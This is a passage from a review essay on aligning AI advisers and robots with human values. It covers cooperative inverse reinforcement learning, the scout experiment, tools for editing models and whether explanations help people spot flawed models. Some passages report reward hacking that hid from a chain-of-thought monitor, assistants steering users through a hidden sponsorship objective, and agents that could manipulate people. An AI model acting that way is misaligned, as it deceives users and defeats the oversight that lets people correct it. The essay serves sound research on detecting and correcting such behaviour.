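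A conflict of objectives may be harder to detect than a factual error, such as a wrong answer to a physics problem. The flight assistants' statements were true, so an argument against the recommendation would have had to mention the price difference or the sponsorship. People may also like an adviser more when its stated reasons resemble their own, regardless of what produced the advice.

### When the user can check the account

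Barez and colleagues discuss the objection that an explanation can be useful even if it does not describe how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model reaches a diagnosis by copying from similar cases but justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still check the textbook reasoning against the patient's symptoms and judge whether the diagnosis is sound. But a plausible justification can also encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors in how the model works.

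A conflict of objectives also matters little if the user can check the recommendation, for example by confirming that the flight is the cheapest one that suits them. Economists have a separate theory for such cases, called verifiable disclosure. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that its models assume a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A customer who knows that the seller has the flight times may then reasonably suspect the worst if the seller doesn't mention them. But this inference works only if the customer knows what to ask about, and few users would think to ask about an airline's deal with a booking site.

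Written reasoning can also help people monitor a model, because even an incomplete account can contain a warning sign. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which the chain of thought exposed models that were exploiting flaws in their reward. When the developers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing the harmful behaviour. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show ordinary users a summary instead of the original reasoning, so users may have less evidence than a monitor does.

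Users can still test a stated reason by changing the facts. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes altering the factor that the model called decisive in the prompt and seeing whether the model's choice changes as its reasoning implies. If a booking assistant recommends the more expensive of two flights and gives the shorter journey as its reason, the user can ask again with both journeys the same length, ideally several times because a model's answers vary. If the assistant keeps choosing the expensive flight, the journey time was probably not the deciding factor, though the user still won't know what was.

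## Can a person and a model converge on shared objectives while they work together?

The booking assistant had an objective before the user typed anything, and the user could only test for it. A robot could instead start a job unsure of its objective and learn what the person wants as they work together. The robot must infer the person's values from their actions, and the person must know what the robot has inferred so far to know what to correct.

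Suppose the delivery robot proposes route B and the person approves. Anyone whose weight on time is between 0.375 and 0.5 would approve, so the robot has learned only that the person's weight is in that range. If the person knew that the robot's working estimate was 0.45, they could correct the estimate before a closure of B sent the robot down the hazardous route A. Without that information, they have no reason to do anything but approve.

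### A game in which only one player knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this situation as a game. A person and a robot act in the same world, and both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ stands for what the person values. Only the person knows θ. The robot has a belief, which here means a probability for each possible θ, and it updates this belief after each of the person's actions.

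The robot's objective from the start is to maximize the person's reward, without adopting the person's desires as its own. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should help with the coffee rather than want some. The robot can earn more of that reward by learning what the person wants, and the person earns more by helping it learn, so nobody has to add teaching or learning to the game as separate goals.

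Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people do whatever is best for the task, as if the robot were not there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show that acting this way can be a poor way to teach the robot. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

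Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would do best to make two staples. But from that choice, a robot that expects people to make whatever they like best can infer only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples.

| The person makes | Worth to the person | The robot then makes | Worth to the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
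| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 by making one of each. By the same calculation, one of each is the better first move whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55).

The person can only do this calculation if they know how the robot will interpret each action. The best pair of strategies for the general game depends on a stronger assumption, that the two players can coordinate perfectly before the person learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan.

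### What the game assumes about people

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that people always choose the best action. Its simulated person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best result the team can expect after that action and β measures how reliably the person chooses well.

In their kitchen example, the person wants soup but the robot expects salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad contains spinach. The person waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that assumes the person is acting as though the robot already knew the recipe doesn't work out that they want soup. A robot that expects the person to teach it infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative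 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger versions of the game and found the same behaviour. Waiting would be wasteful for someone cooking alone, but with the robot there, picking an ingredient was more likely to confuse it.

With four possible recipes, the simulated team cooked the right dish 97% of the time when the person taught and the robot expected to be taught, compared with 46% under standard inverse reinforcement learning. When the person chose very erratically, the success rates fell to 29% and 24%.

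Teaching through actions also depends on convention. Fisac and colleagues point out that pressing a blue button could mean "fetch the blue object" or, if both sides expected it, "fetch the red one". A robot may also mistake ordinary actions for teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proved that in any game where the person and robot share a payoff, a robot that does not know whether the person is teaching is safer interpreting their actions literally. Experiments with human data supported this.

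The hardest assumption to defend is that the person knows the robot's belief. Fisac and colleagues assumed that people could compute it or infer it from the robot's behaviour, with some error, but real teachers can be badly wrong about it. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and responsiveness made it seem to adapt. People changed their demonstrations, exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing, none of which affected what the robot did later.

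Sanneman proposes Transparent Value Alignment, in which the robot infers the person's values through interaction and explains what it has inferred, so that the person can teach it more efficiently. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes several earlier methods in which the robot acts out what it has learned between lessons. An explanation can state the robot's estimate directly, so the person doesn't have to deduce it from the robot's behavior. Sanneman's experiments on reward explanations covered only the robot's side of this exchange.

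### The scout experiment

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested value alignment in both directions at once. Each participant commanded three simulated robot scouts that had to find a safe path across an unknown map of 20 by 20 squares. The team had four goals: reaching the far corner quickly, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. Each goal had a weight, and the weights added up to 1. Only the participants could see the weights.

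The researchers wrote seven sets of weights and gave each participant one at random. Four sets had a single dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one included every goal except resources. The scouts started with an estimate of 0.25 for every goal.

In each round, each scout proposed a path and the participant accepted or rejected it. The scouts always proposed the plan that was best by their current estimate. A proposal they were less sure about might have taught them more, but Yuan and colleagues wanted the proposals to reveal what the scouts were pursuing. For example, if all three paths ignored suspicious devices, a participant who cared about them would know that the estimate was wrong.

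The scouts interpreted the answers in two ways. The literal interpretation is that people tend to accept paths that serve their goals. A commander with weights θ accepts a path with probability

σ(β θ · (f₁ − f₀)),

where f₁ and f₀ describe how well the team does on the four goals with and without that path, β measures how consistently the commander chooses, and σ turns the difference into a probability, as it does in a reward model. Suppose, with invented numbers and a β of 1, that a path gains 2 points on time and loses 3 on devices. A commander with a weight of 0.7 on time and 0.1 on each other goal accepts it with probability 0.75. For a commander with 0.7 on devices instead, the probability is 0.13. If the commander accepts, the scouts therefore move their estimate towards time.

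The scouts also considered why the commander had given these answers rather than others. Three proposals allow eight combinations of yes and no. The scouts assumed that commanders tend to choose the combination that would bring a literal-minded scout closest to the true weights. This gives the update

new estimate = old estimate + ηg + 2β₂η²(g − ḡ).

Here g is the change under the literal interpretation, and η sets the step size. ḡ is the average of g over all eight combinations, where a combination counts more heavily if a good teacher would be more likely to choose it. The constant β₂ reflects how strongly the scouts expect the commander to teach. If the commander's answers favour devices more than the average combination would, the scouts raise the weight on devices by more than they would under the literal interpretation alone. Working out what a good teacher would choose requires the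 true weights, so the scouts used the weights from the literal update instead.

The final analysis included 135 students in three groups of 45. The first group saw only the proposed paths. The second also saw a sentence about each path's main benefit, for instance that it was in the top 1% of sampled paths for saving time. The third group, which received full explanations, also saw how each path would set back the other goals and how the scouts' estimate was changing. The scouts used the same learning method in every group.

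| What participants saw | Rank correlation between the scouts' estimate and the true weights | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanations | 0.4 | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanations | 0.5 | 32.3 minutes |

The correlation is Kendall's, which compares how two lists order each pair of items. It is 1 if they agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If no goals tie, 0.2 means the scouts ordered 60% of the pairs correctly and 0.5 means 75%. The scouts learned significantly more in both groups with explanations than in the group without, and this difference appeared within the first quarter of the game. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant.

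Participants also guessed the scouts' current weights at regular intervals. Those who saw only proposals guessed no better at the end of the game than at the beginning. From the halfway point, people with full explanations guessed more accurately than both other groups. Brief explanations gave a clear advantage over none only at the end. Participants' trust in the scouts did not differ significantly between groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination.

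Full explanations therefore helped people understand the scouts better than brief ones, but didn't clearly help the scouts learn more about people. Yuan and colleagues suggest that participants may have been too busy with the rest of the game to use the extra detail, or that yes-or-no answers gave them no way to use it. Another possibility is that the brief explanations worked simply by describing the paths. A commander who cares about time can accept a path because it is fast, without thinking about what the scouts believe. In that case, knowing the scouts' beliefs may matter less in practice than in the theory.

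The researchers' exclusions also make the differences between groups less certain. Removing people who failed attention checks left 148 participants. The researchers then dropped 13 more whose alignment scores were outliers, of whom seven had received full explanations, two brief explanations and four none. Dropping people for unusual results makes each group look more uniform, which can make the differences between groups look clearer than they are.

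A rank correlation also ignores the size of the weights, so it can be perfect even when the two sides have different objectives, as it would be for the delivery robot and its owner.

The task was easier than most real ones. Participants read their values off a screen, and those values never changed. The scouts started with the complete list of four goals, so the experiment could not test whether a person would notice a missing one. The scouts' explanations also came directly from the estimates they acted on, whereas a robot built like the sponsored flight assistants could explain one set of weights and follow another.

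Yuan and colleagues did not test whether better alignment helped teams complete their missions, leaving that to future work. Because every group's scouts used the same learning method, the results also do not show whether interpreting the answers as teaching helped. Milli and Dragan's work gives a reason to test that separately.

### Agreement that comes from trust

People may also accept a proposal because they trust the robot, whatever their own values are. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, include this in their model. In their simulated search for armed gunmen, the system recommends whether to send an armoured robot into each building first, which prevents injury but takes time. The 54 participants decided for themselves how much each of these mattered. The model assumes that a person follows the recommendation outright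 with probability t, their level of trust, and otherwise makes their own choice. If q is the probability that they would choose the recommended action on their own, then

P(follow) = t + (1 − t)q.

Suppose trust is 0.8. Someone who would choose the recommended action 90% of the time on their own follows the advice with probability 0.98, and someone who would choose it only 10% of the time still follows it with probability 0.82. Their agreement therefore reveals little about their preferences, and it reveals less as trust rises. Refusals are more informative, because the second person is nine times as likely to refuse (0.18 against 0.02), but they are rare when trust is high. The scouts' learning method did not account for trust, so it could have attributed a commander's approval to the commander's values when the approval came from trust.

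Bhat and Shi ran two experiments, one in which the system started with a good guess about people's values and one in which it started without one. In both, the team's objective performance did not improve when the system adopted the values it had learned from each person.

### When the person has to guess the robot's belief

*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a version of the game in which the person makes random mistakes and cannot see the robot's belief. The simulated person estimates that belief from the robot's actions using particle filtering, which starts with 100 guesses. After each action, the method gives more weight to the guesses that made the action likely, then draws a new set in which those guesses appear more often. For example, if the robot fetches spinach, guesses in which it expects salad become more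 common. If that expectation is wrong, the person can then choose an action that corrects it.

Li and colleagues compared their method with three earlier algorithms in a simulated kitchen and on a grid. In the kitchen, their robot came to assign a higher probability to the person's true preference than the others did, and it earned the most reward in the versions with more recipes and ingredients. No real people took part. The simulated person considered the robot's actions only when the algorithm accounted for them, so part of the advantage may have come from a more helpful partner.

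Li and colleagues distinguish between whether the person has correctly guessed the robot's belief and whether that belief is correct. They varied β, which measures how reliably the person chooses well. At 0.5, the person acted almost at random, and neither kind of agreement stabilized. At 1, 5 and 10, the person's guess came to match the robot's belief after about 260, 140 and 80 steps, respectively. But the robot was less sure of the person's true preference at 10 than at 5. Li and colleagues infer that highly rational people are worse at teaching the robot through their actions. In the soup example, a person could know that the robot is unsure whether they want soup or salad and still chop the tomatoes, which is useful for both recipes and so doesn't reveal which one they want.

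They also treat a correct guess about the robot's belief as necessary for value alignment, but that seems to be a requirement of their algorithm rather than of teamwork in general. In the scout experiment, people given full explanations understood the robots better than people given brief ones, yet the robots learned about as much from both groups. Speed is another concern, since even 80 steps is about five times as many rounds as the scouts' commanders played.

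### Telling people what the robot is unsure about

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested a simpler kind of explanation with people. Twelve participants guided a real robot arm by hand to teach it to carry a mug across a table. They had four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, avoid a laptop, and avoid people.

The method looks for objectives that earlier demonstrations left unclear. If the mug stays upright in every demonstration but the distance to the laptop varies widely, the demonstrators may not care about the laptop or may not have been paying attention to it. The robot then names the uncertain feature and asks for more demonstrations.

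Each participant taught the robot in three ways: with no guidance, after watching its current best attempt, and after an explanation that named the uncertain feature. The learned reward function improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale after the explanation, but got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after participants watched the robot's attempt. After watching the attempt, participants often misidentified what the robot needed to learn.

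Most of this benefit depended on how the robot used the new demonstrations. After an explanation, it assumed people were concentrating on the named feature and gave that feature more weight. When Merker and colleagues removed this weighting, demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward function worse, by 0.017. When they applied it to all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. However, the weighting was justified only if the robot had told people what to concentrate on. The explanation was useful partly because it gave the robot a basis for interpreting the person's next action, much as the shared expectation of teaching gave meaning to the cook's pause.

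Explanations did not significantly reduce workload. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. The researchers had told everyone the four objectives in advance and made sure that the explanation always named the right feature. The study therefore did not test what happens when the explanation names the wrong one, such as when a robot asks about the laptop but its error is in how far to stay from people.

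*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) reports that a robot learned a reward function from 12 people's corrections in ordinary language. But the participants saw the robot's path next to the best path under the correct reward function, so they had to describe the difference between the two, which is easier than working out what they themselves wanted.

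### Who moves towards whom?

A person and a robot could also converge because the person changes. Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, argue that people's values, expectations and trust keep changing in response to what an agent does. They propose that agents model this influence and use it, for example by slowing down to rebuild a user's trust. They acknowledge that agents could also use this ability to manipulate people.

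The evidence is preliminary. Students steered a four-legged robot, following instructions to do it either competently or incompetently, while others watched without knowing the instructions. The observers' ratings of competence correlated with the instructions at 0.69. This supports the idea that a robot's movements affect what people think of it, but not the idea that they affect what people want.

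The scouts' commanders could not drift in this way, because their weights stayed on the screen throughout. In a longer partnership, a robot's estimate might come to match a person's reported weights simply because the person has got used to the robot's habits. To tell this apart from successful learning, researchers would need a record of what the person valued before working with the robot.

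## How can a mismatch be corrected once it has been found?

The scouts were still learning their commander's values when they started work, so correcting them was part of the task. Most models that advise people have already finished training. Someone who finds a mismatch in one of these models can adjust its output, edit its internal workings or train it again, and these options require very different amounts of resources.

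### Adjusting the output or retraining

In the pneumonia case, the easiest repair is to replace the cut-off of 0.5 with the clinician's threshold of 0.1. If the model's probabilities are accurate, this requires no new data and no access to its internals. A developer might expect a better result from training the model to reflect how serious the clinician considers each type of error. Developers often do this by multiplying the penalty for errors on patients who have the disease.

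Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested this practice on chest X-rays and a standard benchmark of small images. They gave one class at a time, such as pneumonia, 99 times the weight of any other. They trained some networks with this weighting and others without it, then adjusted the probabilities from the unweighted networks afterwards.

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the adjustment turns a probability q into

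w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)),

where w₁ is the weight on patients with the disease and w₀ the weight on patients without it. For the patient with a probability of 0.3 and the clinician's ratio of 9 to 1, this gives 2.7 / (2.7 + 0.7), or about 0.79. That is above 0.5, so the model now recommends treatment. A patient at exactly 0.1 comes out at 0.5, so the adjustment has the same effect as the threshold rule. The 0.79 is no longer the probability of pneumonia, though, and a screen that showed it as one would mislead the clinician.

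The table gives averages over five training runs. The loss is the weighted penalty on new images, which weighted training tries to minimise. The last column gives the score for the final classifications, using the same weights.

| Class with extra weight | Loss when trained with weights | Loss when adjusted afterwards | Change in loss | Change in value of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | −7.0% | +5.8% |
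| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | −6.2% | +2.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | −4.5% | 0 |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | −1.4% | 0 |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | −27.3% | +0.1% |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | −15.4% | +0.9% |

Adjusting the probabilities after training gave a lower loss than training with weights in every comparison. The decisions improved less, because correcting a probability changes a decision only if it moves the probability across the cut-off. With neither weights nor adjustment to account for the costs, the networks did significantly worse on the weighted loss than those trained with weights.

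Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing incentives to choose from incentives to learn. The weights encourage the model to choose the right output given what it has learned about a patient, but they can make learning to tell patients apart less rewarding.

Suppose half the patients have a 10% chance of pneumonia and the other half a 90% chance. A model that can't tell them apart gives everyone 50%. Learning the difference reduces ordinary log loss by 53%. If the loss weights pneumonia cases 99 to 1 over other cases, the best output for a patient with a 50% chance is 0.99. Learning the difference then only moves the outputs to 0.92 and 0.999, and reduces the weighted loss by 31%. Training follows the slope of the loss, which is flatter with this weighting.

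The explanation has limits. Weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training could be the better choice where the early learning is very easy. A model that learned perfectly would lead to the same decisions under either method. Autor and colleagues also tested only image classifiers and mostly used a ratio far more lopsided than the clinician's 9 to 1. But adjusting afterwards has a practical advantage regardless of the theory, because the doctors whose thresholds for ovarian surgery ran from 5% to 40% could all use one model, whereas weighted training would require a new model for each ratio.

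### Editing a readable model

To fix the asthma problem, somebody has to change how the model treats asthma. Moving the cut-off would not work, because the model would still rank asthmatic patients below others who are equally ill.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presented GAM Changer, the first interactive tool for editing the type of model that Caruana and colleagues had used. People previously had to write code to edit these models. With the tool, a doctor can select part of an input's curve on the screen and flatten it, smooth it, delete its effect or make it rise steadily. Since the model just adds the curves together, editing one leaves the others unchanged.

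The team worked with a doctor to edit the pneumonia model, whose predicted risk dropped suddenly for patients over 100, to about the level of people 30 years younger. The data included few such patients, and the doctors feared that the model would deprive very old people of care, so the team kept the predicted risk flat at those ages. The edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004 and produced two new false alarms among the 28 patients it affected.

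They also removed the effect of asthma, which gave asthmatic patients an average risk. Wang and colleagues call this edit conservative because asthma might well raise the risk. In the invented example from earlier, the edit would raise an asthmatic patient's estimated risk from 6% to roughly 11.5%, still less than half the 25% risk the patient would face if sent home. An editor can delete a misleading pattern in seconds but needs evidence about patients who received different care to find the right number.

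Some edits concern values more than facts. A doctor on the team edited a second model, which predicted whether children needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model predicted a lower risk for children with extremely low blood pressure readings. Many of those readings were probably errors, but the doctor raised the predicted risk anyway, because a false alarm was safer than a miss. Wang and colleagues say they would make different edits if false alarms were the greater danger, as in prostate cancer screening.

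That edit builds the harm of an error into the risk estimate. If another clinician then applies a low threshold because missed cases are worse than false alarms, the same concern counts twice. Changing the curves only to correct facts, and accounting for the harm of errors in the threshold, would avoid this and make it easier for a later reader to work out why somebody had changed a curve.

### Rewriting the rules of a neural network

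A neural network has no curves to drag. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, developed CoExplain, a tool that lets people edit a network through a set of rules:

1. The tool trains a small decision tree to copy the network's answers. In the user study, these trees agreed with the networks on about 97% of cases.
2. The user rewrites the tree, for instance by adding a test for high blood pressure or moving the age at which a branch splits.
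3. The tool converts the new tree into a network. Each test becomes two artificial neurons, one for "true" and one for "false". To require two tests at once, the network calculates max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1 only if p and q are both 1. Where several branches lead to the same answer, it adds them up and caps the total at 1.
4. The user can ask the tool to improve the rules using data. It can adjust only the thresholds, leaving any that the user has locked, or it can also reorganise the tree.
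5. The tool turns the improved network back into a tree and shows it beside the user's version. The user can accept all of the changes or only some.

When it reorganises a tree, the tool minimises

L = L_data + λ_b L_behaviour + λ_t L_structure.

L_data measures errors on the data, L_behaviour measures disagreement with the answers of the user's tree, and L_structure reflects how many insertions, deletions and changes it takes to turn one tree into the other. The user sets λ_b and λ_t with two sliders, so someone who cares strongly about their own rules can raise the penalty for departing from them.

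A preliminary study with 14 people shows why such limits might be needed. Participants wrote rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. They could see a guideline rule that was more accurate than their own, but most preferred rules that made sense to them. One said that focusing on accuracy might lead to illogical choices. Participants did want help with thresholds, such as what counts as a normal resting blood pressure.

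The main study had 43 participants and used the same three tasks. To create a mismatch, the researchers split each dataset into two parts that differed. They trained the network on one part and gave participants a guideline rule based on the other. The rule stood in for a user's background knowledge. Fifteen participants could only read the network's rules, 14 could edit rules by hand, and 14 used CoExplain.

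| Measure | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers that people predicted correctly with the rules in view | 71% | 90% | 91% |
| Model's accuracy on the network's original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the guideline's kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits separating the model's rules from the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
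| Time spent editing | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

The first row averages the three tasks. Editing by hand lowered accuracy on the original kind of data by 19 percentage points, and CoExplain roughly halved that loss. Whether that loss matters depends on which kind of case the model will face. The gains on the guideline's kind of data look large, but the type of tool had no statistically significant overall effect on that measure.

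The design also favoured the two editing groups. They predicted the outputs of rules they had written themselves, and they started from the guideline that the researchers then used to score alignment. Because that guideline came from data, the study tested whether people could make a model follow supplied beliefs about, say, heart disease, not whether they could give it their own values. A participant who thought a missed case was worse than a false alarm could have expressed that only indirectly, by shifting thresholds.

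Chen and colleagues also compared editing against relabelling examples and retraining. In a simulation of the heart disease task, a person would have had to label 148 cases to match CoExplain's average result. At 6.6 seconds per label, that would take about 16 minutes, nearly five times as long as editing took.

### Rejecting an agent's explanation

An agent that learns its reward function from examples can be corrected in a similar way, even if the person never edits the function directly. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a car that learns when to stop from a record of past drives. Every dog in the record was crossing the street with a person, and the driver always stopped. The record therefore fits a reward for stopping for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object. A car that learns the wrong reward may not stop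 for a dog crossing alone.

In their method, a tester chooses a situation from the record and asks the car to explain its reward there. The car shows the reward and how much each feature contributes to it. If the dog contributes almost nothing, the tester rejects the explanation. The car then shows the explanation for another reward function that fits the record, and the tester picks the one that is closer to the right reasoning. The car updates its beliefs by

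P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) × P(D | R) × P(R),

where R is a possible reward function, D is the record of drives and C is the tester's feedback. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, P(C | R) is zero for any R whose explanations conflict with the feedback. The process repeats until the car passes every test. The driving test designed by Brown and colleagues can detect a misaligned robot but doesn't repair it.

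The low weight on dogs is already visible in an ordinary scene, so the tester does not have to imagine a stray dog in advance. Collecting more drives may not help. In simulations with weighted-sum rewards, accuracy stopped improving after 128 drives or similar examples, because further examples from the same source contained nothing new.

If the tester compared random pairs of explanations, each answer would on average halve the set of possible reward functions. Seven answers would rule out more than 99% of the set. Real explanations are not random, and the experiments used 64 comparisons for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks. In the dog example, feedback cut the average penalty from 4.19 to 2.01, close to the best possible 2.00.

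That result came from explanations that showed whether each feature raised or lowered the reward. With saliency maps, which showed only how strongly a feature mattered, the average penalty rose to 15.6, far worse than with no feedback. The tester could confirm that dogs were important, but the car could still learn the wrong sign for their effect on the reward.

Mahmud and colleagues assume all feedback is correct. In the weighted-sum version, one wrong answer can give the intended reward function a probability of zero, which later evidence cannot raise. Their version for neural networks uses a softer penalty. A real tester who gives 64 answers will probably make at least one mistake, so a version for people would need to tolerate errors.

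### Advice that suits one expert

Even a model with the right costs can give advice that isn't worth the interruption. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) presents TeamRules, which builds an adviser from readable if-then rules for one particular expert. The expert decides first. The adviser then either gives no advice or recommends a different decision and shows its confidence, which is the share of past cases in which the rule was right.

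For a case whose true answer is y, the team's expected loss is

a × V(y, ŷ) + (1 − a) × V(y, h) + α.

Here h is the expert's own decision, ŷ is the contrary advice, and a is the probability that the expert accepts it. V is the loss from the final decision, and α is the penalty for making the expert deal with a contradiction. If the adviser gives no advice, the total loss is just V(y, h). The adviser should therefore give advice only if the expected reduction in V from accepting it, multiplied by a, exceeds α.

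In the pneumonia case, if the clinician has decided not to treat the patient whose probability of pneumonia is 0.3, changing that decision would reduce the expected loss from 2.7 to 0.7, a gain of 2. The advice is therefore worth 1 on average if the clinician accepts such advice half the time, and 0.2 if the clinician accepts it one time in ten. If interrupting the clinician adds a loss of 0.3, the adviser should offer the advice in the first case but not in the second.

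TeamRules starts with no rules, then tries adding, removing and replacing them to reduce the team's total loss. It needs records of the expert's own decisions, confidence and responses to advice, collected where mistakes can't harm anyone, so this correction takes more work than moving a cut-off.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules on real datasets with simulated experts. One expert diagnosed heart disease correctly in 90% of men but only 60% of women, and was 97.5% confident about both. Most of the patients were men, but 65% of TeamRules' advice was about women. The expert was nearly twice as likely to accept this advice as to accept advice about women from a conventional adviser, which was trained only for its own accuracy and advised on every case.

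In another case, a miss was penalized three times as heavily as a false alarm, interruptions carried no penalty, and the expert often missed heart disease in younger patients. TeamRules corrected 70.6% of those misses, while a conventional adviser that had also learned from the unequal penalties corrected 49.2%. The expert made 17.6% more errors in total with TeamRules than alone, but nearly all the extra errors were false alarms, and the total penalty fell. But TeamRules made the results slightly worse for older patients, whom the expert already diagnosed well.

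Taking acceptance into account also rewards an adviser for being persuasive. TeamRules limits this because its confidence figures come from the rules' actual record, and persuading the expert of something false would increase the loss. An adviser that wrote its own arguments would need another safeguard. The method also takes the penalties for errors as given, so if an administrator sets α too high, the adviser will give no advice about patients for whom the expert would have wanted it.

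### Who may edit, and what if the edit is wrong?

Seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer on a loan model disagreed about what to change. The model gave worse scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans, but two of those five raised the scores anyway. One of them explained that "we do not want a model to punish people with no debt". A third participant was uncomfortable making the change without asking a finance expert. Another, worried about careless use, warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

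This was the other participant who had raised the scores, reasoning that inputs such as the number of open accounts would already reflect an applicant's inexperience.

GAM Changer offers some protection against bad edits. It shows how each edit affects accuracy for subgroups, flags other characteristics that the affected people share, and keeps a history so that users can undo changes and auditors can review them. When the team edited the risk for patients over 100, for example, the tool showed that the edit mostly affected women. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a user could still introduce a harmful bias, by accident or on purpose.

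CoExplain adds a check against data, which can catch a user's mistaken threshold. But accuracy on past records can't distinguish good edits from prejudiced ones. Correcting the asthma effect makes a model fit the old records less well, because asthmatic patients in them did die less often. A prejudiced rule can improve the fit if the labels reflect the same prejudice, as in the simulated admissions scores that favoured men. Users may also defer to the tool too readily. Participants accepted about 90% of CoExplain's suggested changes, and the study does not show how many they should have refused.

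A second person could review each edit, but giving that person more explanation may not make them more alert. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants were most likely to rate an unfair model as fair in the two conditions with the most explanatory information. Information about how a model treats different groups looks more promising. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), such explanations reduced several gaps between races and between sexes in people's parole decisions without significantly changing overall accuracy. A reviewer of an edited model would therefore probably learn more from its error rates for each group than from a longer account of its rules.

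Reviewers also bring their own values. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) asked people how a content moderation system should treat one sentence compared with another, and found that answers varied with age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity. Models trained on different groups' answers also performed differently. If only one group edits a shared model, everyone else who uses it gets that group's idea of fairness.

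The number of people an edit affects therefore matters. A clinician who changes a personal threshold affects only their own patients and can explain the choice to them. Deleting the asthma effect changes the advice for every clinician who uses the model, so it needs medical evidence and approval from someone with the authority to give it. Some companies already divide the work this way. One data scientist in the GAM Changer study said a legal compliance team inspected their models' behaviour and decided which inputs to keep.

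## Do explanations help people notice a faulty model and decide better?

Tools for editing a model are useful only once somebody has noticed that it needs editing. Many experiments have tested whether explanations help people notice, but nearly all used models that had the same goal as the people, such as finding the right diagnosis or price, and sometimes made mistakes. Very few have directly tested whether people can recognise a model with a different goal.

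An inaccurate model often contains something that looks wrong, such as an input with far too much weight, but the pneumonia model with a cut-off of 0.5 may not, since its probabilities are right and the reasons behind them are medically sound. The experiments on inaccurate models still show whether people use explanations critically at all.

### Can people catch the mistakes of a model they can read?

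*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a large early test. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same prediction. Some also saw the model's formula, a weighted sum of either all eight inputs or just two (floor area and number of bathrooms).

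The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It therefore valued an invented one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same flat with one bathroom. Participants who could see the formula had the information needed to notice the problem, but in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, they stayed closer to the inflated price than participants who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

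Participants who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but this better understanding didn't help them correct the model's predictions.

The last two experiments suggest why seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they used the model, and seeing the formula no longer had this effect. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again did worse when there was no warning, but the warning essentially removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably overloaded people with numbers and distracted them from the flat itself.

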